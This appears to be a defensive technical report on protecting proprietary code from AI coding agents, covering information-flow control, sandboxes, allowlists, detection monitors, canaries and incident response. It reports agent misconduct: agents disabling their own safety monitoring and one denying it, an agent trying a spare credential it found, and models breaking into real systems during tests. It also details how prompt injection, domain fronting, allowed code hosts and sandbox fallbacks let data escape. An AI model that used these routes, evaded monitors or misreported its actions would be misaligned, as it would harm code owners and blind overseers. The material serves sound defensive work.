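CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, explains how it works:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from an outside text, such as a date, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools and can't give the planner instructions.
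4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies policies written in Python to the call and its labels, and allows or denies it.

A planted instruction can make the second model return a wrong date, but it can't add a step to the plan.

The labels can also record whether a value came from a trusted source, so that untrusted text can't control what the agent does. *SPA* (2026) calls this integrity, while the rule about readers protects confidentiality. Somebody still has to choose which values to check. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the policy for sending an email requires a trusted subject and body but not a trusted address. The agent may therefore use an address it found in an untrusted email, which is reasonable for a reply but dangerous when sending a confidential report.

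#### When labels spread too far

If everything written after a piece of private text is also labelled private, the assistant soon can't post anything in public, even "We'll look at this on Monday". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case as "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless.

FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), reduces the problem by storing sensitive results outside the planner's context. The planner can pass a stored result to another tool without reading it, so the planner's later output doesn't inherit the result's label.

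This also interrupts the user less often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counted how often agents needed a person's approval across a set of tasks. With the model o3-mini, a basic agent needed 48.2 approvals. An agent that asked only when a call failed the label check needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. All three completed about the same share of tasks.

### Who writes the rules, and how much work they lose

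The designs rely on models to different degrees, so a model's mistake does different damage in each.

| Design | Who sets the limits | What a model's mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, for each request. People can add fixed rules | Allow an unneeded call or block a needed one |
| SkillScope | A model, for each version of a skill | Leave a needless step in the skill, or carry it out despite the condition |
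| Causal gating | The people who write the tool contracts | Misuse a tool that is visible, but not one that is hidden |
| Elastic least privilege | The agent's owner and the company's security team | Use up the budget and stall the task |
| CaMeL | Developers write the flow rules, and a model writes each plan | Produce a plan that the rules block |

Model-written rules are the only practical choice if each request needs its own policy. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how good such rules are. For 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, they generated 3,551 possible tool calls, most of which the task did not need, and checked which ones each defence would allow. They gave more weight to calls that could do more harm, so allowing a payment counted 27 times as much as allowing a calendar entry.

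The tests covered Progent, CaMeL and three other systems. AC4A has a model write a policy for each task, while Permission Assistant and Claude Code's auto mode have a model judge each call. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the policies and judging the calls.

| Defence | Unneeded access left open | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
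|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| List of permitted tool names | 35.5% | 100% | Not run | Not run |

The top four are too close in the first column to rank because their margins of error overlap. They differ much more in how many tasks they stop the agent from finishing. Progent blocked none, while AC4A blocked about two-fifths of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. Auto mode blocked few tasks but left about three times as much unneeded access open as the others, and was not much stricter than a plain list of tool names.

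For example, in one banking task, the user asked the agent to raise a rent payment to 1,200 after a notice from the landlord. Progent allowed the correct change but would also have let the agent set the rent to 0.01, while CaMeL refused both changes.

Sharma and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, making the decisions. All four defences that could use it allowed fewer of the needed calls, and Progent now reduced task completion by about five percentage points. Results also varied between identical runs. In three runs with Sonnet 5, AC4A left between 9.6% and 13.6% of the unneeded access open. A company therefore can't rely on a single test of a model-written policy, because the model may write a different policy for the same request next time.

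Progent's attack success rate was 1.0%, but the study found that it would have allowed the harmful calls in 34 of 609 attacks, or 5.6%. Some attacks therefore probably failed only because the agent ignored the planted instruction, and better attacks could succeed more often. *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a blog post, reports that testers at the US standards institute NIST hijacked agents in 81% of attempts with new techniques, compared with 11% for the baseline attacks.

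AgentDojo has no coding tasks. Writing rules for a coding agent's shell would be harder than writing them for a payment tool, because a single shell command can do almost anything.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST defines least privilege as restricting users, and processes acting on their behalf, to the minimum access necessary for their assigned tasks. This definition already covers AI agents, since they are processes acting on behalf of users. NIST is also preparing versions of its security controls for AI agents, which are expected between late 2026 and 2027, according to a blog post. Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards* reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has asked for comments on a possible project about how agents should identify themselves, so that work is at an early stage.

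On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on adopting AI agents. The risks listed in CISA (2026) include privilege escalation, in which an agent gains more access than it should have, and gaps in accountability. Elastic least privilege would help with both because it caps the agent's access and keeps a permanent log of what it granted.

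OWASP's voluntary list gives three causes of excessive agency: unneeded tools, unneeded permissions, and high-impact actions taken without a person's approval. Causal gating deals with the first and Progent with the second, but neither fully deals with the third. Progent can send expansions of its policy to a person for review, but a payment that the policy already allows goes through without review.

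Whether any of the designs meets NIST's definition depends on what counts as an assigned task. If the task is a single request, none of the five defences Sharma and colleagues tested fully complies, because each left some unneeded access open. But a company could argue that the task is the agent's whole job. If that job covers all 50 of the developer's repositories, even the token with 1,998 excess operations might comply.

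## Restricting the agent's files and network connections

Per-task rules are hard to write for a coding agent's shell, but the operating system can set limits that don't depend on how a command is written. It checks each attempt to open a file or a network connection, and it applies the same limits even if a planted instruction has misled the agent.

### Ways to enclose an agent

The oldest method is to run the agent under a separate user account. Operating systems can stop one user from opening another's private files, so the agent can't read SSH keys that only the developer may open. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex's strongest sandbox on Windows can run commands under dedicated accounts with few privileges. It can also use firewall rules, which are needed because a separate account doesn't restrict network access.

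A second method keeps the agent under the developer's account but attaches file and network rules to each command. Claude Code and Codex do this with Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. Any program that the command starts inherits the rules.

A container lets programs see only the folders the developer has put in it. But it shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a program that exploits a flaw in the kernel may escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Docker's sandboxes use small virtual machines that start almost as fast as containers, according to the-gigi (2026), a blogger who compared ways to confine Claude Code.

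The files an agent can reach usually matter more for preventing leaks than how strongly the agent is isolated. A developer who shares their whole home directory with the agent's virtual machine gives the agent every key in it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs without its own sandbox in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login.

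An outbound proxy running outside the enclosure controls the agent's network access. All traffic has to pass through the proxy, which checks each requested address against a list of allowed ones, called an allowlist. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* stresses that file limits and network limits are both necessary. An agent with an open network can send out any key it can read, and an agent that can change any file may be able to give itself network access.

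### A blocked read and a blocked upload

Suppose a developer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox and blocked the agent's access to the home directory, except for the current project. The agent reads a web page containing a planted instruction to send the developer's cloud keys and source code to `collector.example`.

If the model requests `cat ~/.aws/credentials` and the framework's permission check wrongly approves it, the operating system still blocks `cat` from reading the file because the path is outside the area the sandbox allows. The model might try again with a Python script, but that would fail too because Python runs from the same sandboxed shell.

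The model then packs up the source code, which it is allowed to read, and tries to send it to `collector.example` with `curl`. The sandbox can reach the internet only through the proxy, and `collector.example` isn't on the proxy's list of allowed domains, so the code stays on the laptop. The proxy asks the developer whether to allow the connection, or blocks it outright if the company has configured it that way.

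The attack can still succeed if the developer lets a command run outside the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude Code prompts the model to work out why, and the model may try to rerun the command outside the sandbox, which requires the developer's approval. A developer who is tired of approval requests could easily say yes. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents these retries. GitHub's Copilot CLI also offers them by default.

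### Rules in the agent and rules in the operating system

The sandbox stopped `cat`, but it would not have stopped Claude Code's built-in file-reading tool, which runs in the framework. A guide from the University of Vermont distinguishes two easily confused kinds of rules. A `Read` deny rule is part of Claude Code's permission settings, and Claude Code checks it before a tool runs. A `denyRead` rule is part of the sandbox settings, and the operating system enforces it only on shell commands.

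If a developer writes only the `denyRead` rule, the built-in tool can still read the file. The `Read` rule is safer because Claude Code also adds that rule's paths to the sandbox's configuration.

When an agent's program applies permission rules to shell commands, it can check only the text of each command, which may not show what the command will do. Docker warns that its agent's permission rule for `secrets.env` can miss `./secrets.env`, though both name the same file. Copilot CLI looks for web addresses in the text of commands such as `curl`, but GitHub acknowledges that it doesn't detect an address stored in a file that the command reads. If the user has already approved Python, a script can therefore contact an unapproved address.

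Overlapping rules can also cause problems. In *Antigravity CLI workspace permission vs. .env permission*, xfox reported that Google's command-line agent read a `.env` file without asking, although its settings required it to ask. Google's staff could not reproduce this, so it may have been a fault in one user's setup.

Rules for the model's tools also don't cover what the framework does by itself. When cereblab's prompt told Grok Build not to open any files, the framework uploaded the repository anyway. A deny rule for the reading tool would probably have failed too, because the upload didn't use that tool.

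A user called wetlink commented under cereblab's analysis that `disable_codebase_upload = true` in Grok's local settings file blocked the repository upload. This gave users their own switch, in addition to the one on xAI's server. But Grok's program enforced the setting, and wetlink warned that an automatic update could change what the setting does.

### Default settings of current agents

According to the makers' documentation, Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default, while Claude Code and Copilot CLI do so only if the user turns the sandbox on or a company requires it. GitHub (2026) released Copilot's sandboxes as a public preview in June.

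| Agent | What commands can read | What commands can change | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, sandbox off (default) | Anything the user's account can, if the command passes review | The same | Open to commands that pass review |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | Nearly the whole disk | The project folder | Approved domains only |
| Codex, default for a folder under version control | At least the workspace | The workspace and temporary folders, except `.git` and Codex's own settings | Off |
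| Copilot CLI, sandbox off (default) | The working and temporary folders, as far as the program can detect paths | The same | Asks about each address it detects |
| Copilot CLI, sandbox on | The repository, plus selected system and developer-tool files | The working and temporary folders, `.git` and some caches | Internet open, local network closed |

Claude Code's optional sandbox limits network access but lets commands read most of the disk, which can include SSH and cloud keys unless the user blocks access to them. Copilot's optional sandbox keeps commands out of most of the home directory but doesn't restrict internet access.

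Copilot's sandbox also lets commands read the settings of package managers so that installations work. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* says this includes the access tokens stored there. Since commands can also reach the internet, a planted instruction could send such a token to an attacker. Someone used a stolen token for npm, a package manager, to publish the unauthorised version of Cline. Turning off "Allow dev tool access" stops commands from reading these settings, but some installations will then fail.

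Codex has the strictest default limits on sending data out. OpenAI specifies where Codex may write but is less clear about what it may read, so a user with keys elsewhere on the disk should explicitly deny Codex access to those paths.

#### What the unattended modes change

Copilot CLI and Codex both have a `--yolo` option for running without interruptions, but its effects differ. In Copilot CLI, it removes the approval checks for tools, paths and web addresses. The sandbox is a separate setting, which GitHub suggests using to reduce the risk. In Codex, `--yolo` removes both the approvals and the sandbox. It also switches web search from OpenAI's stored copies of pages to live pages, which an attacker can change.

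Codex users who only want to stop approval prompts can choose `--ask-for-approval never`, which leaves the sandbox in place. Commands that the sandbox blocks then fail without a prompt.

Claude Code's auto mode interrupts the user less often, but its classifier can misclassify a command, so it doesn't replace limits set by the operating system. A more permissive setting, `bypassPermissions`, allows everything, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines.

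### How data gets out through an allowed address

An allowlist controls which sites an agent can contact, but not what it sends them. Many developers allow `github.com` because their work depends on it, and anyone can open an account there. Anthropic warns that broad entries like this one can let data out.

Attackers used code hosts this way before agents existed. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attack techniques, notes that uploads to a popular code host are well hidden if computers on the network already use it. The connection is also encrypted, so an ordinary network monitor can't read the contents.

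OpenAI's example of a permission profile has the same gap. The profile denies access to `.env` files, but it allows `api.openai.com` and every subdomain of `github.com`, including `api.github.com`, where a program can create repositories and upload files. Commands run under this profile couldn't read a password in `.env`, but they could send out the source code.

The vendor's address is harder to remove from the allowlist, because a cloud agent can't work without it. If the vendor accepts file uploads there, a plain allowlist can't stop the agent from uploading files with an attacker's key, which is the attack CapSeal guards against.

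Even if the agent is limited to downloads, a program can leak a password by putting it in the web address it requests. Codex's stored search results help prevent this because the site's owner never receives a request.

A program can also get past many proxies by disguising its destination. An encrypted web request includes the site's name twice, once unencrypted and once inside the encryption. Claude Code's built-in proxy checks only the unencrypted name. In a technique called domain fronting, a program puts an allowed site's name there and the name of another site on the same hosting network in the encrypted part. Companies can install a proxy that decrypts the traffic and checks both names, but that proxy can then read every password in the traffic.

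Copilot's sandbox includes a credential broker that limits some of these routes. Commands receive placeholders for the user's Git and GitHub credentials, and a local proxy inserts the real ones. According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, each Git credential keeps its original limits on host and repository path. But the credential for GitHub's command-line tool works across GitHub, so an agent could probably still create a public repository for its screenshots. Users can turn that credential off.

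### Programs outside the sandbox

Some parts of an agent can run outside its sandbox. In Codex, these include app connectors, browser-control tools and MCP servers. But Copilot's sandbox covers local MCP servers by default once the user turns it on.

Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests exempting `docker` commands from it. A user who instead lets the sandbox connect to Docker's control socket effectively gives the agent access to the whole computer. The agent could then start a container, attach the developer's home directory to it and read the keys stored there.

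A file that an agent changes inside the sandbox can later run outside it. If the agent edits a build script and the developer then runs it in an ordinary terminal, the script has the developer's full access. Git hooks create the same risk, because they are small programs in the `.git` folder that Git can run automatically, for example at each commit. Codex therefore makes `.git` read-only by default. Copilot's sandbox lets commands write to `.git` so that they can make commits, but an agent following a planted instruction could use the same access to add a hook.

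### Sandboxes that fall back or were never closed

A sandbox may also fail to start, and some agents then continue without it. CrewAI, a framework for running teams of agents, had a tool that ran Python code in a Docker container. If Docker was unavailable, the tool silently switched to a weaker sandbox inside Python.

CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) reports that CrewAI's weaker sandbox blocked a list of Python modules, but the list left out `ctypes`, which lets Python code call C functions. An attacker who got a planted instruction to the agent could use `ctypes` to escape the sandbox and run commands on the host.

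Two related flaws didn't involve the sandbox, so even a perfect container for the Python code would not have fixed them. One tool for loading data could read any file on the server, and CrewAI's search tools could fetch content from internal addresses, including those of cloud services.

CrewAI's makers replied that they had documented the fallback and that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available. That is a lot to expect of users, since Docker can stop at any time and the tool didn't clearly show when it had switched to the fallback. The company received the researcher Yarden Porat's findings in January, and the advisory came out in March without a complete fix. By 20 May, CrewAI had removed the tool, recommended outside sandboxes instead and fixed the other flaws.

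Claude Code has a milder version of the same behaviour. If its sandbox can't start, perhaps because a Linux package is missing, it shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. That may be acceptable when a developer is watching, but nobody sees the warning during an overnight run. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code stop instead. Codex on a Mac refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the chosen policy, and so does the Copilot app.

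Even specialists can fail to isolate an agent from the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Someone could probably have found the mistake beforehand by requesting an ordinary web page from inside the test environment.

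Developers can do the same with their own agents by placing a fake key in a forbidden folder, trying to read it from inside the sandbox, and then trying to contact an address that isn't on the list. Both attempts should fail. `codex sandbox` runs a chosen command under Codex's limits, and on a Mac it can log what the sandbox denied. In Copilot CLI, `/sandbox policy` only lists the paths and network settings in force, so trying to break the rules gives better evidence that they work.

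### What confinement costs

A sandbox can save the user time. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because commands within the sandbox's limits no longer needed approval. This figure doesn't measure security, but people may read the remaining prompts more carefully.

There is less evidence on failed tasks and slower builds. Anthropic calls the slowdown minimal but gives no figure. It lists some tools that don't work in the sandbox, including Docker and `watchman`, which some test programs use to detect changed files.

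Copilot's credential proxy breaks tools that don't accept its security certificate. It also breaks tools that sign each request with a key instead of sending the key, because they can't use a placeholder. File rules can have side effects too. If a user blocks `.env` before the file exists, Copilot CLI creates a folder with that name, which will cause problems for any program that expects a file.

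These failures can lead users to weaken the sandbox. A user who sees three builds fail in a morning may well turn it off for the session. Unless the company forbids it, Copilot offers that option in the same prompt that reports the blocked command. If the user approves a retry outside the sandbox, the command also receives the real values of any masked credentials.

### An arrangement for a proprietary repository

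A company can get most of the protection without building anything new. OpenAI's own use of Codex is a reasonable model. In *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI says it requires the sandbox, allows expected destinations and asks for approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain. For a private codebase, the following arrangement is somewhat stricter:

1. Make a fresh clone of the one repository in a container or virtual machine, and don't share the home directory with it. A fresh clone leaves out the developer's local branches and discarded commits. If the task doesn't need the history, leave that out as well.
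2. Install the project's packages before the agent starts, then remove any credentials used for the installation. Codex's cloud version works this way. It makes secrets available only during setup and runs the agent offline by default.
3. Run the whole agent inside the enclosure, with its own sandbox on if the container supports it. Deny `.env` and key files, and give the tests a separate settings file with fake values.
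4. Make the agent stop if its sandbox can't start, and turn off retries outside it.
5. Allow network connections only to the model's provider and, if necessary, the company's own package server. Leave out public code hosts.
6. Have the agent save its changes as a patch. A developer reviews the patch, including any build scripts, and pushes it from outside.
7. Repeat the read and upload tests after each update to the agent or the container.

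With this arrangement, the agent could not have read the spare token at PocketOS or published screenshots on GitHub. If it followed a planted instruction to push the code to GitCopies, the proxy would block the push. The developer would have to attach screenshots by hand and install new packages from outside. That is tolerable for a bug fix but tiresome for a project that changes its packages every day.

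The proxy still can't block an upload to the model provider's own address, as in cereblab's 12 GB test of Grok. In a test of about 3 GB, cereblab saw Grok send files straight to Google's storage address, though the log of that run is lost. The allowlist would have blocked that upload. To guard against uploads to the provider itself, the company has to choose a provider it trusts with the code or run the model on its own machines.

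## Detecting a leak and limiting its damage

Limiting an agent's access still leaves some routes for leaks, including at least the one to the model's provider. A company therefore also needs a way to detect leaks. It can keep several kinds of records for this, but each kind misses some leaks.

### What each record contains and misses

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little an agent's own record can show. Someone adds an instruction to a citation-checking skill that tells the agent to run a script before reporting its results. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys to `drop.example.net` and then checks the citations as usual. The agent's transcript contains one command, which finished without an error.

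The theft is obvious in a record of system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to an address. In this example, the upload program `curl` opens the private key and then connects to the attacker's server.

| Record | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's transcript | The model's messages, its tool calls and their results | What happens inside a script, and anything the framework does by itself |
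| Framework's tool log | Tool calls with their times, sometimes the framework's own uploads | Whatever the maker chose not to log |
| MCP gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its MCP servers | Each call to a server, with its arguments and the reply | Shell commands, editor extensions, and what a server does with the data |
| System-call trace | Files opened, programs started and addresses contacted | The contents of encrypted traffic, and actions on other machines |
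| Network records | Addresses, times and amounts of data | The contents, and often which program sent them |
| Decrypting proxy | The contents of requests | Traffic that bypasses the proxy, and data encrypted before sending |
| Audit log of the service | What someone did with an account, from any machine | Files read on the laptop, and activity on other services |

People often don't look beyond the transcript because the agent's work seems fine. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent passed every test in all three runs. In 16 of them, the agent did something unrelated to the task in at least one run, most often contacting a service it didn't need. They also mention a case disclosed by OpenAI in which an agent already had the right data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public text-sharing site just to get a web address that its browser tool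 could cite.

A framework's log can show uploads that the model never requested. In a comment on cereblab's analysis, wetlink reported 339 queued repository uploads in Grok Build's local log. One session covered an entire home directory. But a queued upload may fail, and the maker can stop logging uploads in the next update.

Network records are easy to collect for a whole company, but an address doesn't always identify a service. Many services share the servers of a content-delivery network, a company that passes on traffic for its customers. One version of the detector tested in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) missed every agent whose model provider used such a network.

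A decrypting proxy works only with programs that accept its certificate, as Grok did. Even then, it could not have revealed the contents of ZCode's archive, because the app encrypted the archive before trying to upload it.

Of these records, only the service's audit log covers what a thief does with a stolen key on another computer. But the log may attribute an agent's actions to someone else. As McDaniel notes, an agent can use any credential it finds, so searching the logs for its official identity reveals only some of its actions.

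### The measurement that cereblab retracted

Even an accurate measurement can lead to the wrong conclusion if it covers only part of the machine. Grok Build had prepared several gigabytes of repository data for upload, and cereblab used `nettop`, a Mac program that shows network traffic, to check whether the data left the laptop. The reading covered only one running process and came to less than 1 MB, so cereblab concluded that the large uploads had failed and that Grok had deleted the data locally.

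The reading may well have been right for that process, but a separate process handled the uploads. Some of the data also went directly to Google's storage addresses, so counting only the traffic to xAI's server would have missed that data. The proxy recordings showed that the conclusion was wrong.

Another early draft erred in the other direction by taking an empty local upload queue as evidence that Grok's uploads had succeeded. The queue also empties when Grok gives up on an upload.

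To avoid the first mistake, a tester should start by measuring all the data leaving the machine, either at the router or at the edge of a virtual machine that runs only the agent. They can then subtract what the machine sends when the tool is closed. If the machine sends 3 GB more with the tool running, something has uploaded about 3 GB, even if the tool's main process sent almost nothing. The tester can then work out which process was responsible.

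A low traffic total can rule out the upload of a large repository, but not the theft of a password. A password takes up a few dozen bytes, far less than the normal variation in a laptop's traffic, so the tester has to search the contents of the traffic to find a leak that small.

### How to use canaries

A canary makes this search much easier because the tester knows exactly what text to look for. A full test takes five steps:

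1. Create a different fake secret for each hiding place, in the format of a real one, and keep the list on another machine.
2. Put one in a file the task needs, one in a file it doesn't need, and one in an old commit whose contents a later commit deletes.
3. Send the machine's traffic through a decrypting proxy and run a normal task.
4. Unpack any archives in the recorded requests, then search everything for each canary.
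5. Leave some canaries in place after the test, and set up an alert for any attempt to use one.

A plain text search usually can't find a marker inside a compressed file, so the file has to be unpacked first. In the Grok tests, cereblab had to decompress one archive and rebuild a repository from another before the markers became visible.

A canary from a file the agent opened during the task will normally appear in the requests to the model. The tester should investigate if a canary appears in a request to any other address or comes from a file that nobody opened.

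For the last step, the canary can be a fake cloud key that grants no access but triggers an alert when someone tries it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key, so false alarms should be rare. The key can also reveal an agent that tries credentials it finds, as the agent at PocketOS did with a spare token.

#### The chance that a thief picks a canary

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for a thief who takes one credential at random. With *m* real credentials, *k* canaries and a probability β that the detector misses a leaked canary, the chance of an alert is:

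`P(alert) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)`

In a small test, the detector missed 1% of leaked canaries. If a thief picks one key from a set of five real keys and five canaries, the chance of an alert is therefore 49.5%. With 20 canaries, it rises to 79.2%. This assumes that the thief can't tell real keys from fake ones. A settings file that names the key a program uses would reveal which one is real. But a thief who copies every key gets the canaries too.

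Canaries did less well in Chauhan and Revankar's attack tests. A detector that searched the model's output for canaries caught 30% of attacks made in a single message, with no false alarms. In 50 artificial conversations where the attacker extracted the secret bit by bit, a canary detector caught only 6%. A monitor that added up small leaks over the whole conversation caught 90%, though this test was small and the researchers built it themselves.

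Their complete system caught 94% of the single-message attacks and raised false alarms on 1.8% of harmless requests. But part of it reads the model's internal activity, which customers of a commercial model usually can't access.

#### What a silent canary doesn't prove

If no canary turns up, a leak may still have happened:

- The tool may have encoded or encrypted the text, or sent only part of it. It may also have sent an image, as in the screenshot leak that text scanners missed.
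- The canary may have been in a place the search didn't cover. Chauhan and Revankar's detector doesn't check the arguments of tool calls, where an agent often puts credentials.
- The thief may have taken a real key and left the canary, or may not have tried the stolen keys yet.
- The thief may want only the source code and have no reason to try a key.
- The maker may have switched uploads off on the day of the test.

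### How well detectors work

Researchers have begun to test automated monitors that look for suspicious behaviour in general. Researchers often rate a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless session. A perfect monitor scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare the agent's visible activity with its system calls. The researchers recorded both in 4,047 sessions and tested ten detectors on 12 kinds of attack.

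In one kind of attack, a tool quietly read credentials and wrote them to a log. Detectors that had only the transcript and other visible activity averaged 0.586, not much better than guessing, while those with system calls averaged 0.976. Visible activity was more useful for detecting an attack that used planted text to change what the agent wrote, giving 0.906 compared with 0.703 for system calls. Detectors with both sources averaged at least 0.83 on every kind of attack.

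Detection also depends on the rules applied to the system calls. The default rules of Falco, a common monitoring program designed for servers, scored only about 0.57 in this study. Bühler and colleagues replaced them with their own rules, which raise an alert if an agent reads secrets, changes files outside its workspace, gains extra privileges or contacts an unapproved address.

They then ran five tasks, each five times with a malicious skill and five times with the malicious instruction removed. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 malicious runs. Their system, AgentSpy, detected 14 of those attacks and raised no alerts in the 32 runs without an attack. In all four attacks it missed, a script added an attacker's server to the project's Git settings, but the agent never uploaded anything to it. An agent following the GitCopies instructions would probably have triggered an alert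 only when it began to upload the code.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested detectors that a company could run at an MCP gateway. Using only the tools' names and basic data about each call gave an AUROC of 0.64. The best model that also used the contents of the calls and replies reached 0.975. A company that wants this level of detection must let the gateway read everything its agents send to their tools. On a second dataset with shorter sessions, the same model reached only 0.758.

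Other researchers check skills for malicious content. The system in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) combines a file scan, a monitored run and a language model's judgement. *SkillGate* (2026) describes a check that uses fewer resources and runs while a coding agent is in use.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacks or malicious skills caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpy | System calls during a task | 14 of 18 (78%) | 0 of 32 runs |
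| Zavrak's best model | Contents of tool calls and replies | 92.7% | 7.1% of harmless sessions |
| Chauhan and Revankar's canary detector | The model's output | 30% | None |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Skill files and a monitored run | 85% | 5 of 60 harmless skills |
| *SkillGate* | Skill files | 76.9% | 1.13% of harmless skills |

The detectors faced different attacks, so the table can't rank them. It does show that catching most attacks usually came with some false alarms.

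Monitoring system calls doesn't seem to slow agents down much. *AgentSight* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 2.9% across three programming tasks. Bühler and colleagues found no significant difference, but they made only ten runs per condition, so their test could have missed a small slowdown.

Zavrak's detector can evaluate a session only after it ends, and King and colleagues also analysed completed sessions. An agent can upload a repository in seconds, so such a detector might help a company respond quickly but wouldn't prevent the leak.

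### How false alarms swamp rare leaks

A false-alarm rate of 7.1% sounds tolerable until a company applies it to all its sessions. Suppose its agents run 100,000 sessions a month and ten of them leak something. If Zavrak's best model performed as well there as in the test, the result would be:

| Sessions | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a leak | 10 | About 9 |
| Without a leak | 99,990 | About 7,099 |
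| Total | 100,000 | About 7,108 |

Only about one alarm in 770 would be real. If each alarm took five minutes to check, checking them all would take the company nearly 600 hours a month, and its reviewers would soon expect every alarm to be false.

The general formula uses the detection rate *r*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the base rate *b*, which is the share of sessions that contain a leak:

`share of alarms that are real = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))`

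For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.01%, or one in 10,000 harmless sessions. None of these tests was large enough to show a rate that low. AgentSpy raised no false alarms in 32 runs, but that result is statistically consistent with a true rate as high as 9%.

The base rate also explains why a detector can look much better in a benchmark than in use. In *SkillGate*'s benchmark, about one skill in 11 was malicious, and 87.5% of the skills the detector flagged were malicious. At the 0.16% rate that Liu and colleagues found in a real marketplace, only about 10% of the skills it flagged would be malicious.

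Many false alarms arise because leaks resemble ordinary work. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that flagged between 52% and 58% of harmless sessions in which the agent had stored memories. It raised an alarm whenever an agent looked something up in its memory and then sent a message. Both an attacker's instruction and a request to email the team about a deadline produce this sequence. The detector did not check the recipient, which is the only difference between the two cases.

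A company can get more use from its monitors by reserving immediate alerts for events that rarely have an innocent explanation, such as an attempt to use a canary or an unfamiliar program opening a private SSH key. It can use the less precise detectors to choose which sessions to review first.

### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

An agent with all the user's access can edit any log and stop any program that the user can. It might do so without trying to hide anything, for example by deleting old logs to free disk space or turning off a tracing program to speed up a build. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents using its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring during their tasks and that one agent then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

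Research monitors don't always have this protection either. King and colleagues ran their tracing program in the same container as the agent. They acknowledge that a malicious agent could in principle interfere with it, and they left that problem for future work.

The monitor should therefore run under an account the agent can't use, preferably outside the agent's container or virtual machine. It should send each record straight to another server, where the agent has no permission to change or delete it. That server should also raise an alert if the records stop arriving, since an agent might still cut the connection. The separation fails if an administrator's key for the monitoring system is in a `.env` file that the agent can read.

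### What to do after a leak

A company that discovers a leak should take these steps in order, though different people can work on some of them at the same time:

1. Cut the agent's access. Stop the session, disconnect the machine or container from the network, and suspend any account the agent or a thief is using. Don't wipe the machine yet, because it may hold the only evidence of what happened.
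2. Preserve the logs. Copy the transcripts, framework logs, network records and audit logs to a place the agent can't reach. Do this promptly, because Claude Code deletes its transcripts after 30 days by default, and cereblab lost the recording of one large Grok upload when a later test overwrote it. The copies may contain passwords, so they need protection too.
3. Revoke and reissue the credentials. Include every key the agent could read, unless a complete system-call trace shows which files it left alone. Then check that the services reject the old keys, since Cline's maintainers revoked the wrong token and left the stolen one working. Search the audit logs for new accounts or keys that a thief may have created, because these survive the replacement of the original key.
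4. Check forks and personal accounts. Chen and colleagues found secrets in forks after developers had deleted them from the originals, and most of the leaked screenshots were under employees' own usernames. Search for distinctive text from the leaked files as well as for the project's name. Also look for unfamiliar servers in the project's Git settings, and for any skill in which an agent has saved the leaky method.
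5. Establish which history was exposed. Find out which branches and commits left the machine, and search all of them for secrets. If this turns up an old password that still works, return to step 3.

The third step shouldn't wait for a full investigation. If a thief may already have a key to the production database, the company should revoke it within minutes, even if that interrupts a service. Replacing a key that turns out to be safe takes some time, but the company could lose its data if it leaves a stolen key active.

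Replacing a leaked credential works because the company or its supplier controls the service it gives access to. But anyone with a copy of the source code can read it, run it or search it for weaknesses without the company's cooperation. The company can ask a code host to take down a public copy and ask the recipient to delete theirs, but it can't confirm that no other copies exist.

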